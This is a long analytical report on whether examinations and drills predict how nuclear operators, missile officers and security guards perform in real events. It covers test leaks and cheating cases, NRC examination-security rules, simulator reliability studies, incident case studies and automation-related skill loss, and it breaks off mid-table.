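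Two of the four people the board found to have cheated had done so on the company's examinations. The board also argued that a rational candidate would have little reason to cheat on these, since they were useful practice for the NRC's.

The NRC policy memo *TMI-1 Restart Board Partial Initial Decision on Cheating* said the board's main conclusion was that the integrity of the training and testing programme had failed. The board still decided in favour of the restart, partly because the NRC had re-examined all the candidates in October 1981 under its strictest procedures yet. The board disagreed with Milhollin, who had found the overall integrity of the operations staff inadequate.

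### Y-12: a result that was too good

Guards at Y-12 were tipped off before four mock attacks on 26 June 2003, which the site ran to gather data for its security plan. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would lose two of the four decisively. The tip-off came to light after they won all four and the site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation.

*Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2004) found that two of the defenders had watched computer simulations of all four attacks the day before. The order of the attacks was supposed to be secret, but anyone who had seen the simulations could tell from the first moves which attack had begun. The two defenders said this hadn't affected what they did or told others to do. The inspector general concluded that the results were unreliable.

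Several of the more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors interviewed described a pattern going back to the mid-1980s. They said managers told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, and either replaced weaker guards with better ones before a test or kept six or seven extra guards armed and waiting. They also said guards parked trucks in useful places to shoot from, and that some made themselves impossible to "kill" by putting the batteries in their laser gear backwards or smearing the sensors with mud or Vaseline.

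The investigators found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them. Witnesses had accused two employees of leaking, but both denied it. They said the company trained guards to defend the site's most vulnerable points, which were also the likely targets in a test, so a guard could easily mistake good preparation for a leak. That explanation is plausible for some of the accounts, but not for the one about Vaseline.

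The accounts illustrate why it helps to distinguish knowing a test's date from knowing its content. A manager who knows only the date can bring in better guards and keep extra ones on standby, but would need to know where the attack will come to park a truck in the right place.

Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, had a reason to want good results because it received a fee that depended on the department's evaluation of its performance. It also helped to plan the tests that its own guards took. The investigators recommended that the department consider whether one contractor should both supply the guards and help to plan their tests.

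If the site manager had accepted the four victories, planners would probably have treated the two predicted defeats as errors in the computer model. The false result could then have weakened the security plan as well as overstating the guards' performance.

Y-12 had another leak nine years later. After intruders broke into the site in July 2012, the department sent inspectors to examine its security, including what the guards knew. *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (Friedman, 2012) reports that on the night of 29 August, during the inspection, an inspector found a copy of the guards' knowledge test, with the answers, in a patrol vehicle.

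Federal officials had emailed the test to the company running the site, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard contractor. The email contained no specific instruction to keep the test secret. It then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated the test as a "training aid", according to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. They told investigators that they hadn't noticed its heading, "Y-12 Protective Force Test Key". The inspector general doubted this but couldn't disprove it. The contractor later lost its job guarding Y-12, Oak Ridge Today reported.

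### Missile officers: when 90 percent wasn't enough

The Air Force officers who would launch America's land-based nuclear missiles used to take written tests every month. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers. Investigators had discovered this by accident when they searched some officers' phones during an illegal drug investigation and found test answers in the text messages.

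The Air Force eventually implicated about 90 officers, nearly half of the launch officers at the base, and removed nine commanders. The pass mark was 90 percent, and many who cheated could probably have passed honestly. But commanders used the scores to decide on promotions, so officers felt they needed 100 percent. The Air Force responded partly by grading the tests only as pass or fail.

Candidates at Three Mile Island faced a different pressure, the fear of failing. Nuclear operators mostly face that same pressure, because their requalification examinations decide whether they keep working and a perfect score is worth little more than a comfortable pass. A plant could still create pressure for high scores by ranking its crews or tying bonuses to their results.

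These cases don't give a good estimate of how common cheating is, because investigators learned only of the people who got caught. The ways they were caught also give little confidence that other cheating would be detected. An unrelated drug case exposed the cheating at Malmstrom, and at Y-12 in 2012 somebody left the answers in a vehicle. In 2003 the manager had an independent prediction to compare with the result, without which four wins out of four would have looked like evidence of an excellent guard force.

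A leak is hard to notice in any test that nearly everyone passes, such as the emergency drills and force-on-force exercises, because it would usually produce the result everyone already expected. If evaluators wrote down beforehand how well they expected a crew or guard force to do, and where it was likely to have trouble, they could at least notice when the results were different.

### The rules on examination security

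The NRC's rule on operator examinations, 10 CFR 55.49, prohibits both plant licensees and individual operators from compromising a test. In the eCFR text from July 2026, a test is compromised if any activity affected its "equitable and consistent administration", or would have done so if nobody had noticed. The rule covers preparing, taking and grading tests.

The rule also applies "regardless of intent". Under such a rule, investigators of the 2012 leak at Y-12 wouldn't have needed to decide whether the guards really thought they had a training aid. A leak counts even if someone discovers it in time, so a plant can't excuse one by replacing the test.

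However, "equitable and consistent" describes fairness between candidates, and a test can be fair but too easy. If instructors spent the month before the test drilling every crew on burst steam generator tubes, and the test included a burst tube, no crew would have an advantage over another, though all would find the test easier. Whether that breaks the rule probably depends on whether the instructors knew what was in the test.

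The NRC turns the rule into a checklist for inspectors of requalification. In the January 2025 version, its main safeguards deal with the fact that a plant's crews take their tests in different weeks:

- Fewer than half of the written questions, job performance measures and scenario events may repeat items that the plant has already used in the same training cycle.
- Crews tested in different weeks must face a variety of major accidents, and tests must also differ from year to year.
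- During a testing week, the plant must keep people who have finished an item away from those who haven't started it, or watch them.
- The plant must control access to the simulator, for example with locked doors, and look after the test papers. These include procedures that candidates have marked up and logs they have kept.
- Operators who wrote, tried out or gave test items to others may not meet the same items in their own tests.

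A "no" on the checklist can lead to a finding, usually with a violation of section 55.49.

Even with the limit on repeated questions, a leak can turn a fail into a pass. Suppose an operator would get 70 percent on a written examination with 30 questions, when the usual pass mark is 80 percent. The plant may repeat up to 14 questions from earlier weeks. If a friend on another crew gives the operator the answers to all 14, and the operator gets 70 percent of the other 16 right, the expected score is about 25 out of 30, or 84 percent, which is enough to pass.

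The NRC could ban repeats, but plants would then need a new test for every crew. Some tests would be harder than others, and new questions would contain more errors. Repeating some items also makes it easier to compare crews. The present limit on repeats is a compromise. It relies on operators not discussing the test when they return to work, because plants can easily separate them for a morning but can't keep five crews apart for five weeks.

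Section 55.49 covers only the tests that Part 55 requires, so it doesn't apply to emergency drills or force-on-force exercises. Now that plants may write the scenarios for mock attacks, the planners and controllers will have more to keep secret. The inspector general questioned a similar arrangement at Y-12. The NRC could reduce the risk of leaks by adapting the last item on its own checklist to bar anyone who helped write an attack from defending against it or briefing the guards who will.

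## How well do passed tests predict performance in a real event?

Even without leaks or cheating, a pass is limited evidence of how people would handle a real accident. The yearly operating test has at least two simulator scenarios, so evaluators may be judging a crew on only two successes.

### What a few passes can prove

Suppose a crew has a fixed chance *p* of failing any scenario, and that the result of one scenario doesn't affect the next. Its chance of passing *n* scenarios in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with an unbroken run of passes, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that would produce such a run only 5 percent of the time:

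*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Passes in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A crew that fails nearly four scenarios out of five would still pass both parts of a two-scenario test about one time in 20. At two scenarios a year, a crew would need almost 30 years of unbroken passes to show, by the same one-in-20 standard, that its failure rate is no higher than 5 percent, and most of its members would have retired by then.

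There is good reason to believe that a licensed crew would fail less than 78 percent of the time, but it comes from evidence other than the two scenarios. The crew's members passed a licensing examination, and instructors see them in the simulator several times a year.

The figures for guards are also uncertain. The NRC rated two of the 33 force-on-force exercises in 2025 (6 percent) as ineffective, which gives an exact 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 20 percent for the underlying failure rate. Pooling the results from 2023 to 2025, when three of 106 exercises were ineffective, narrows the interval to about 0.6 to 8 percent. These ranges don't measure the chance that a real attack would succeed, because the mock attackers aim for weak points and the guards know the date. No armed team has ever attacked a US nuclear power plant, so there is no real attack to compare the exercises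 with.

All these calculations assume the results are independent, which they aren't. The NRC usually held two exercises per visit, against the same plant with the same defensive plan. If both tend to have the same result, the 106 exercises provide little more information than the 55 inspections they came from.

Operators at one plant have even more in common, because they learn from the same instructors on the same simulator. If five crews each run two scenarios a year, the plant could record 100 passes in ten years, which would lower the highest plausible failure rate to 3 percent. But if a valve stays open in the simulator and would close in the real plant, all five crews will have the same false belief about it, and none of the 100 passes will reveal this.

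The formula also treats the scenarios as a random sample of the emergencies a crew might face, but plants choose them partly for convenience. NRC's *Operating Experience Smart Sample (OpESS) FY 2010-02*, a guide for inspectors, lists situations that simulator sessions tend to leave out. Some happen so late in an accident that the session would run out of time before reaching them. Others, such as a long loss of the compressed air that works many valves, may give evaluators little to grade. In a simulated fire, the crew often just calls the fire brigade, whereas a real fire might force the crew to cut power to equipment it needs.

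A low average failure rate can also hide a weak crew. If nine crews out of ten never fail and the tenth fails half its scenarios, the overall failure rate is only 5 percent. With two scenarios a year, the weak crew would pass both one year in four.

Pooling results from many crews can show which tasks are difficult, particularly if all the crews face exactly the same accident, but it doesn't identify the weak crew.

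### Fourteen crews and four accidents

The best experiment of this kind took place at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. It tested human reliability analysis, the methods engineers use to estimate how often people will fail at a task. Plants use these estimates when calculating the risk of core damage.

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes how 14 crews of licensed operators from one plant each went through four simulated accidents they hadn't seen beforehand. Two began with a burst steam generator tube and two with a complete loss of feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil. Each pair consisted of an ordinary version and a harder one.

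In the harder burst-tube accident, a steam pipe broke at the same moment as the tube, and the radiation instruments that normally reveal a burst tube stopped working. In the harder feedwater accident, two of the three gauges for the steam generators' water level stuck slightly above 12 percent while the real level fell to zero. The procedure required the crew to start "bleed and feed" when two gauges read below 12 percent. In this emergency cooling method, the crew opens the pressuriser's relief valves and pumps in fresh water.

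The researchers also recreated part of the accident at Three Mile Island. Late in the harder burst-tube accident, a pressuriser relief valve stuck slightly open after the crew had used it. The control panel correctly showed the valve as open for half the crews, but showed it as closed for the other half. Each crew had five minutes to order the block valve shut.

| Task | Crews that missed the deadline, with good instruments | Crews that missed the deadline, with misleading or missing instruments |
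|---|---|---|
| Find and isolate the steam generator with the burst tube | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators boil dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Order the block valve shut | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |

Simulator problems reduced the number of usable feedwater runs from 14 to 10. On the first two tasks, crews failed one of 24 attempts at the ordinary versions and 14 of 24 at the harder versions. A plant that tested these crews only on the ordinary versions would not have known how often they would fail the harder ones.

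Missing a deadline was often less serious than it sounds. All 14 crews eventually isolated the right steam generator, even in the harder version. The seven crews that let the steam generators boil dry all started bleed and feed within the next 25 minutes, although one had only a minute to spare. The five-minute limit for the block valve was nearly impossible to meet for crews with the wrong indication, because the clearer signs of a leak appeared later. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* cautions that several deadlines were stricter than those in a typical plant risk study, which raises the failure rates. The crews also had fewer people than usual.

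At Halden, crews from one plant differed a great deal in how fast they moved through the same emergency procedures and which routes they took, although analysts often assume that detailed procedures will lead trained crews to do roughly the same things. The researchers had expected these differences because they had designed the accidents to unfold according to what the operators did, so an early choice could change the state of the reactor they faced later. In the harder burst-tube accident, most crews never met the written condition for switching to the right procedure and worked out what had happened from the rising water level in one steam generator.

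Teamwork explained some of the variation. When crews had to lower the reactor's pressure, a minor pump fault distracted two of them, causing one to miss the deadline. The researchers largely blamed poor leadership. Some of the crews that had trouble with the feedwater accident were watching the level gauges but were too absorbed in trying to restore the water supply to ask whether the readings made sense.

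Even in a small sample, seven failures out of ten is fairly strong evidence that a task is hard, since the exact confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 35 to 93 percent. But a record of no failures in 14 is weak evidence that a task is safe. The study used a Bayesian calculation, which updates a rough prior assumption with the results, and found that such a record was compatible with failure rates from 0.01 to 13 percent.

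### How well could specialists predict the failures?

Thirteen teams of analysts estimated the crews' failure rates without seeing the results. They had detailed descriptions of the accidents and used various established methods. For a given task in the burst-tube accidents, the highest estimate was often about 100 times the lowest, even after the researchers discarded the most extreme estimate at each end. In the feedwater accidents, it was closer to 10 times the lowest.

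Many teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Some correctly described what would give the crews trouble but didn't raise their estimates of failure enough to match. Teams tended to be too pessimistic about recovery, predicting that a crew that started bleed and feed late would probably miss the next deadline too. In the simulator, new information kept arriving and every late crew recovered. No method was consistently cautious, so a regulator couldn't make up for the errors by choosing the most pessimistic one.

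Some of the teams complained that they hadn't been able to visit the plant or talk to its trainers. A later NRC study let analysts do both at an American plant. Nine teams watched a crew in training, interviewed the instructors, and then predicted how four crews would perform in three accidents on the plant's own simulator. Their estimates were somewhat better and varied less, but the teams still disagreed significantly. Teams using the same method sometimes got similar numbers for different reasons, which suggests that part of the agreement was luck.

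Four crews are too small a sample to show much about crew performance. Even if all four succeed at a task, the true failure rate could be as high as 53 percent.

These studies tested the analysts' methods, but they are also relevant to the ordinary operating test, because the people who write a plant's scenarios have to guess which accidents would expose a weakness in its crews. They know their crews much better than the analysts did, but they have less time, and they are looking for weaknesses in training they designed themselves.

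### Twenty-five thousand training results

Another way to get more evidence is to record what crews do in their existing training. *The SACADA database for human reliability and human performance* describes an agreement between the NRC and the operator of the South Texas Project plant to build a system for this. South Texas began using it in 2012, and a few other plants followed.

Before a session, the instructor describes the conditions of each small task, such as noticing that a pump has stopped supplying emergency cooling water. Afterwards, plant staff record how the crew did. *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates* (Chang and Franklin, 2018) reports a total of about 25,000 results, each for one crew on one task. The NRC has published part of the data, up to March 2019, sorted into tasks such as detecting alarms, reading meters and diagnosing the situation.

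With this much data, researchers can compare similar tasks that differ in one respect, such as whether the crew can diagnose the problem from a written rule or has to reason it out. They can also test common beliefs about human error, such as the idea that people cope with added difficulties up to a threshold and then suddenly start to fail. Researchers looked for this pattern in an early analysis of about 7,000 results and didn't find it.

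The 25,000 results cover roughly 2,000 actions, an average of only about a dozen attempts at each, and many combinations of conditions have no results. The plants take part voluntarily and assess their own crews. Because they share the data for use in risk analysis, they have little reason to inflate it, but an instructor who is used to a crew's habits may not notice flaws in them.

The database's error rates come from simulators. Chang and Franklin, both NRC staff, explain that analysts must adjust these rates before applying them to an actual accident, because the stress, crew make-up and standard for success may differ. In 2018, the NRC had not yet developed a method for collecting the same kind of data from actual events, so the size of the adjustment was largely a matter of judgement.

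The agency had previously tried to work from real events alone. Specialists studied incident reports in detail, about one a month, and had covered only around 20 when the project stopped in 2011. They chose incidents in which people had made serious mistakes. The reports didn't show how often other crews had done the same task correctly, so nobody could calculate an error rate.

### Has anyone compared test scores with real events?

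No published study appears to compare the test scores of nuclear operators, emergency staff or guards with how the same people later performed in real events. The nearest research compares one simulator with another. For example, an NRC report compares Korean data from licensed operators on full-scale simulators with data from students on simplified ones.

Studying whether test results predict performance in a real event would be difficult because serious events are rare, crews change members, and each plant writes its own test. Nearly everyone passes, too. If 100 crews took the test and each then faced a serious accident, a 5 percent failure rate would leave only five failed crews to compare with the other 95.

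When a crew fails, the plant also retrains it before putting it back on shift. If the retraining works, that crew should do as well as the rest in a real event, and the test would look useless as a predictor even though it had correctly identified a crew that needed retraining. Researchers would have to compare crews that passed, for example by how long each took to complete its critical tasks.

Ordinary reactor trips would be a reasonable place to start comparing crews' simulator performance with their work in the plant. Trips are far more common than accidents, and the plant's computers record them second by second. Evaluators could grade the crew's response on the form they use in the simulator. Most trips are easy to handle, so evaluators wouldn't learn much about how crews would perform in a severe accident, but they could check whether crews that communicate well and watch the right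 instruments in the simulator also do so in the plant.

Without such a comparison, the best evidence comes from individual events that investigators have studied closely.

### Robinson: two fires in one evening

On 28 March 2010, an electrical cable short-circuited and caught fire at the H.B. Robinson plant in South Carolina. The NRC's special inspection report, *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant* (2010), is unusually helpful because it covers the crew's training as well as its actions.

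The fire started at 6:52 p.m. A breaker that should have isolated the cable didn't open, the reactor tripped automatically, and part of the plant lost power. The power loss left several drain valves open, so steam kept flowing out of the steam generators and cooled the reactor too quickly. The crew didn't realise how quickly it was cooling. After eight minutes the pressure had fallen so far that emergency injection started by itself. The cooling continued for another 25 minutes and stopped only because an instrument circuit unexpectedly lost power, which closed the main steam valves.

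Meanwhile, another valve had closed and cut off the cooling water to the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. Overheated seals can fail and let coolant escape. The seals had a second source of cooling, but the tank that supplied it was running low, and an automatic switch to a larger tank had failed. The crew noticed the closed valve after 39 minutes and reopened it six minutes before the second source gave out.

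Nearly four hours after the first fire, the operators tried to reset the relays that protect the generator. They hadn't checked that the original fault was gone. The reset sent power back into damaged equipment and started a second fire.

The plant released no measurable radioactivity. The NRC estimated the chance that an event like this would lead to core damage at about 1 in 24,000, which is high enough to justify a special inspection.

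Training on the simulator had given the crew a wrong expectation about the seals. In the real plant, the cooling valve closed when its power supply was interrupted, but in the simulator it stayed open because the programmers had made it respond only to water flow. The fidelity rule requires plants to look for this kind of discrepancy, but the plant found it only after the event.

The training had also led operators to expect something that didn't fit this event. In practice scenarios, they usually reduced power before a coolant pump stopped and the reactor tripped. Rapid cooling and emergency injection were the normal result at low power, but injection is less likely at full power. Two members of the crew told the inspectors they had known injection was coming because a pump had stopped, so they didn't look for another cause.

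The tests had also left out the hardest part of the task. No scenario in the crews' continuing training had been as complex as the real event, and none had taken one operator away for a long time to deal with a fire. At Robinson, the fire procedure occupied one of the three licensed operators at the controls for about half an hour, and the other two said afterwards that they had missed having a third person to check the panels. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island had already criticised simulator training for omitting accidents with multiple failures.

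Conditions on the night were worse than in a typical test. According to the NRC guide for inspectors, the plant had only its minimum shift, some of the crew were working in unfamiliar positions, and the technical adviser had been on shift for about a month.

However, the simulator tests had revealed the crews' main weakness. The inspectors looked at six sets of crew evaluations from the two years before the fire, and four contained criticisms of how crews monitored or controlled the plant after a trip. In February 2008, for example, evaluators noted that a crew did not know steam valves were open and had not tried to control the temperature, which is very close to what happened in 2010.

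The inspectors read those evaluations knowing what they were looking for, and similar comments may be common at plants that never have a serious fire. Even so, the written criticisms were much more useful than a list of passes would have been. The plant had the information but didn't correct the problem well enough.

The emergency plan worked better. After the second fire, the shift manager declared an alert, the plant notified the authorities on time, and the emergency centres opened properly. But during the first fire, the shift manager and the technical adviser had both become absorbed in checking whether to declare an emergency, and lost track of the reactor's temperature and water level. A drill that tested only emergency classification could have recorded an accurate and timely decision without showing what the crew had neglected while making it.

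Afterwards, every crew at Robinson spent a week on remedial training with scenarios as complicated as the real event. Insurance Journal (2013) reported that the NRC had increased its scrutiny of the plant, partly because of inadequate training.

### Fukushima: a cooling system nobody had run

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the operators of Unit 1 had to rely on the isolation condenser, which none of them had ever used in actual operation. It is a tank of water above the reactor. Steam from the reactor flows through pipes in the tank, condenses and runs back down, so it can cool the core without pumps.

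After the earthquake on 11 March 2011, the unit's two condensers started automatically. They cooled the reactor faster than the procedure allowed, so the operators stopped both and then ran one of them on and off by hand, as they had been trained to do. That condenser happened to be off when the tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out its power, including the batteries that ran the instruments.

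The control room was now dark, and the operators had no reliable way to tell whether the condenser was working. A leak-detection circuit had also signalled the condenser's valves to close when the circuit lost power. Someone checked for steam coming from the building and saw a little, which was ambiguous. Managers in the plant's emergency centre believed for hours that the condenser was cooling the reactor. When some indicator lights came back in the early evening, the operators opened the valves. The steam stopped soon afterwards, and by the time they closed the valves again, fearing that the condenser's tank was empty, the core was probably already melting.

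The Japanese government's investigation committee found that nobody on the shift had run the condenser before, and that neither the shift staff nor the managers understood well enough how it would behave without power. An operator who had seen and heard it running at full capacity would have known that it produces a huge, roaring cloud of steam, and that a faint wisp meant it was hardly working.

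The operators knew how to open and close the valves but had no way to judge the condenser's state without instruments. A conventional scenario in a working simulator would probably not have exposed this gap, because the operators would have had instruments to read.

It is less clear that better practice would have saved the reactor. Some of the valves were inside the containment, where nobody could reach them, and may have been partly closed. But if the managers had known at 4 p.m. that Unit 1 had no cooling, they could have made it their priority and started looking much earlier for another way to get water in.

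### Y-12: hammering on the wall

Guards at the Y-12 weapons plant regularly fought mock battles against trained attackers. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences and reached the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium. They had time to paint slogans, splash blood and hammer on the wall before a guard confronted them.

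The fence sensors worked, but the Energy Department's inspector general found that guards had become used to frequent false alarms, and that a camera that could have shown the activists had been broken for months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive didn't promptly take control of the activists.

A force-on-force exercise hardly tests any of this. The defenders know that an attack is coming, so they don't have to decide whether an alarm is real, and the equipment is likely to be in good order for the exercise. The guards' problem also differed from that of the airline pilots, who were slowed by surprise. Months of false alarms had taught the guards that an alarm usually meant nothing.

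The intrusion doesn't prove that the guards would have lost to armed attackers. Explosions and gunfire are harder to mistake for maintenance, and the guards might have fought well once they understood what was happening. But an armed team could have used the same delay to get into position, and a mock battle that begins with alert defenders would overestimate the guards' chances.

The department's limited-notice tests of how quickly guards respond to an alarm come closer to the missing task. Inspectors would need to run them often, and on ordinary nights, to get enough results to be useful. This should be practical because each test is short.

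### North Anna: a practised emergency

On 23 August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake shook the North Anna plant in Virginia harder than its designers had planned for. Both reactors tripped, and the plant lost its connection to the grid. Its four emergency diesel generators started automatically, but one broke down less than an hour later because of a coolant leak. The operators connected the plant's spare backup generator and kept both reactors cool. An NRC inspection team concluded that the operators had followed their procedures and protected the public.

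This was close to what the operators had rehearsed. They must practise losing electrical power every year, and a generator that fails after starting is a natural complication for an instructor to add. Their instruments mostly worked, and the crews recognised the situation at once. The automatic systems also helped them early on. Even so, the crews succeeded with real equipment during an earthquake that nobody had expected.

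North Anna doesn't show how reliable such crews are, since one success in one attempt is compatible with almost any failure rate. Robinson, Fukushima and Y-12 are equally poor evidence of how often trained people fail, because investigators write hundreds of pages about events in which operators make mistakes and far fewer about events in which they do what they practised. The published cases therefore probably make the tests look less useful than they are.

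## What happens to operator tests when automation does more of the work?

The crews at North Anna did well at something they had practised. As plants automate more tasks, operators get less practice, especially at tasks the automation rarely gets wrong.

Operators at many plants, for example, used to control the water level in a steam generator by hand during startup. This was difficult because adding cold water collapses some of the steam bubbles, so the gauge can show the level falling at first even though the steam generator holds more water. An operator who responded by adding more could overfill it and trip the reactor. Many plants now have digital controllers that control the level better than operators did.

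Operators who controlled a steam generator's water level by hand learned to move the valve a little and then wait. They also learned how the steam generator behaves, so they could tell a harmless dip from a leak or a faulty gauge. Once a controller does the job, operators use this skill and knowledge less. If a failed gauge then makes the controller switch to manual, an out-of-practice operator has to take over with misleading instruments.

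The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators may need the most training when automation is so reliable that they seldom have to step in.

Nuclear operators are in a slightly better position than most, because they already do nearly all their accident practice on a simulator. Even routine work can be rare. At a plant with five crews and one startup a year, each crew handles a startup about once in five years. A few extra simulator hours could replace much of the practice that a digital controller takes away. But someone has to notice the loss and schedule the hours, and the operating test will reveal a decline in skill only if its scenarios include a failure of the automation.

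### Hand skills and diagnosis

Casner and Geven, who tested airline pilots on unfamiliar emergencies, also studied what happens to pilots who let automation do most of the flying. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), they and their colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and non-routine flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying, and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

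The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

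The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown by hand over the same years, so it can't show how much skill these 16 lost to automation. The link with mind-wandering is also only a correlation. But if operators are like pilots, they could keep passing a job performance measure on starting a pump by hand while getting worse at noticing that a pump has stopped. The simulator scenarios are more likely to reveal this, particularly if a controller or an instrument fails without an obvious alarm.

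Some evidence from medicine suggests that performance can drop quickly. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for colonoscopies. The system marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

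Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). Afterwards, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Other things may have changed at the same time, however. The researchers didn't randomly choose which doctors were exposed to AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The doctors were also busier. The study included 74 percent more colonoscopies from the later period than from the earlier one, for a total of 1,382 in the later period, including those done with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved alone a few months before. Randomised trials have generally found that such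 systems raise detection, which suggests that workload or the mix of patients explains part of the drop.

Three months also seems too short for doctors this experienced to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the computer to mark it. That habit would be just as bad for patients, but a test might not detect it, because someone who knows an examiner is watching will probably look harder. A nuclear operator who has stopped checking an automatic system on quiet night shifts could likewise check it carefully throughout an operating test.

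### Crews in digital control rooms

Nuclear crews have taken part in fewer studies of automation than pilots have, and the results are less clear.

The usual expectation about automation's effects comes from laboratory experiments. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 of them and found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload. It also made people less aware of what was going on and worse at taking over after a failure. The harm was greatest when the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do.

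Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and didn't find it. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they questioned whether results from simple laboratory tasks apply to professionals doing complicated work. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment wasn't a proper test of the effect.

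Both sides could be partly right. Licensed operators know their plant far better than a student knows a laboratory task, and this may protect them when automation fails. But an experiment lasting a few days shows how people use automation, but not how years of using it affect their skills. No published study appears to have followed nuclear operators over the years after their plant automated a task. Requalification records from a plant that modernised its control room could show whether operators' performance changed, but only if the plant used similar scenarios before and after.

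Digital systems can also change how a crew works together. In a 2002 study for the NRC, Emilie Roth and John O'Hara observed and interviewed crews training on a control room with computerised procedures. The computer gathered the readings for each step, so the supervisor no longer had to ask the other operators for them. This was faster and gave those operators more time to watch the plant, but they had also relied on the questions to know where the supervisor was in the procedure. Crews had to learn to share this information deliberately. A test that grades only whether a crew finishes its critical tasks would miss that change.

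### Reactors that need nobody to act

If a reactor's operators do not have to act in an accident, it may matter less whether they have kept their skills. Part 53, the new framework for advanced reactors, applies this idea in its rules on who must take which tests.

The framework divides plants into two classes, which eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines. In an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", the safety case may depend on people acting in some accidents. In a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", it doesn't. eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* lists five conditions for the second class:

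- The plant meets the NRC's safety criteria without relying on anyone to act.
- Its risk assessment shows acceptable results for the accidents it analyses, again without human action.
- The designers' division of work between people and machines leaves no safety function dependent on a person.
- The plant responds to accidents only through features that credible human errors can't disable and that wouldn't credibly need manual operation if equipment failed.
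- The extra layers of protection, known as defence in depth, don't depend on an important human action.

The condition on human error is probably the hardest to meet, because it covers what people might do wrong as well as what they might fail to do. A reactor whose crew could credibly cut back its cooling by mistake, as the crew did at Three Mile Island, wouldn't qualify. A designer can meet the condition by relying on physics, for instance by letting heat pass from the reactor vessel into the surrounding air, or by engineering protection against mistakes.

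Operators at plants that depend on human action still need individual licences from the NRC. Under eCFR's *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, they must take a complete requalification examination at least every 24 months, and anyone who fails comes off duty until they pass a retake. But the rule doesn't prescribe a yearly operating test or the list of 27 training events. The plant licensee proposes the methods and pass criteria, as well as a programme for keeping operators in practice that replaces the fixed number of shifts per quarter. The NRC must approve all of these.

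The simulator rule is stricter than the present one because the licensee must correct discrepancies promptly, but looser because the licensee may leave one uncorrected if it can justify that the simulator will remain suitable. This exception is sensible for a lamp of the wrong colour. It would be riskier for a valve that behaves differently from the real one, as at Robinson, because instructors may not foresee which accidents the difference will matter in.

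At a self-reliant plant, eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general licence to anyone whose job may involve the reactor's controls, without an individual application. The NRC can suspend a person's licence, and the plant must send the NRC a list of these operators every year.

The facility licensee trains and examines generally licensed reactor operators. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires practice on the controls of the plant or a simulator, but sets no maximum interval between requalification examinations. The licensee proposes the interval in a programme that the NRC must approve. That programme may also let the licensee waive "any or all" of the examination requirements. For individually licensed operators, only the NRC can grant a waiver, and only for the initial examination.

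These operators still have serious responsibilities, which CustomsMobile's *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators*, a copy of the rule, lists. They include understanding the reactor's data, evaluating emergency conditions, starting a shutdown, directing maintenance staff and notifying the authorities. Starting a shutdown may take only the push of a button, and an operator is unlikely to forget how. Evaluating an emergency requires the kind of thinking that the airline pilots found hard, and operators at these plants may have very little to think about. A good requalification examination would therefore mostly test whether operators can recognise when something is wrong, which the rule allows but doesn't require.

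Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, the plant must also keep the staff its approved plan requires and make sure its design still meets the five conditions. If a modification made human action necessary, the plant could no longer justify lighter testing.

### The microreactor proposal

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed another framework, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) would again classify plants as "operator-dependent" or "operator-independent", depending on whether anyone has to act.

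To qualify for Part 57, an applicant would have to show that even a worst-case accident would give a person outside the plant's controlled area no more than 1 rem of radiation, a little over what the average American receives from all sources in a year and a half. The reactor could also contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that broadly supports the proposal, points out in its analysis *Part 57* that this limit would admit some designs larger than a microreactor, including NuScale's power module.

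The frameworks differ in how often they test operators and how closely the NRC controls their training:

| Plant | How an operator gets a licence | Requalification examination | NRC approves the training programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
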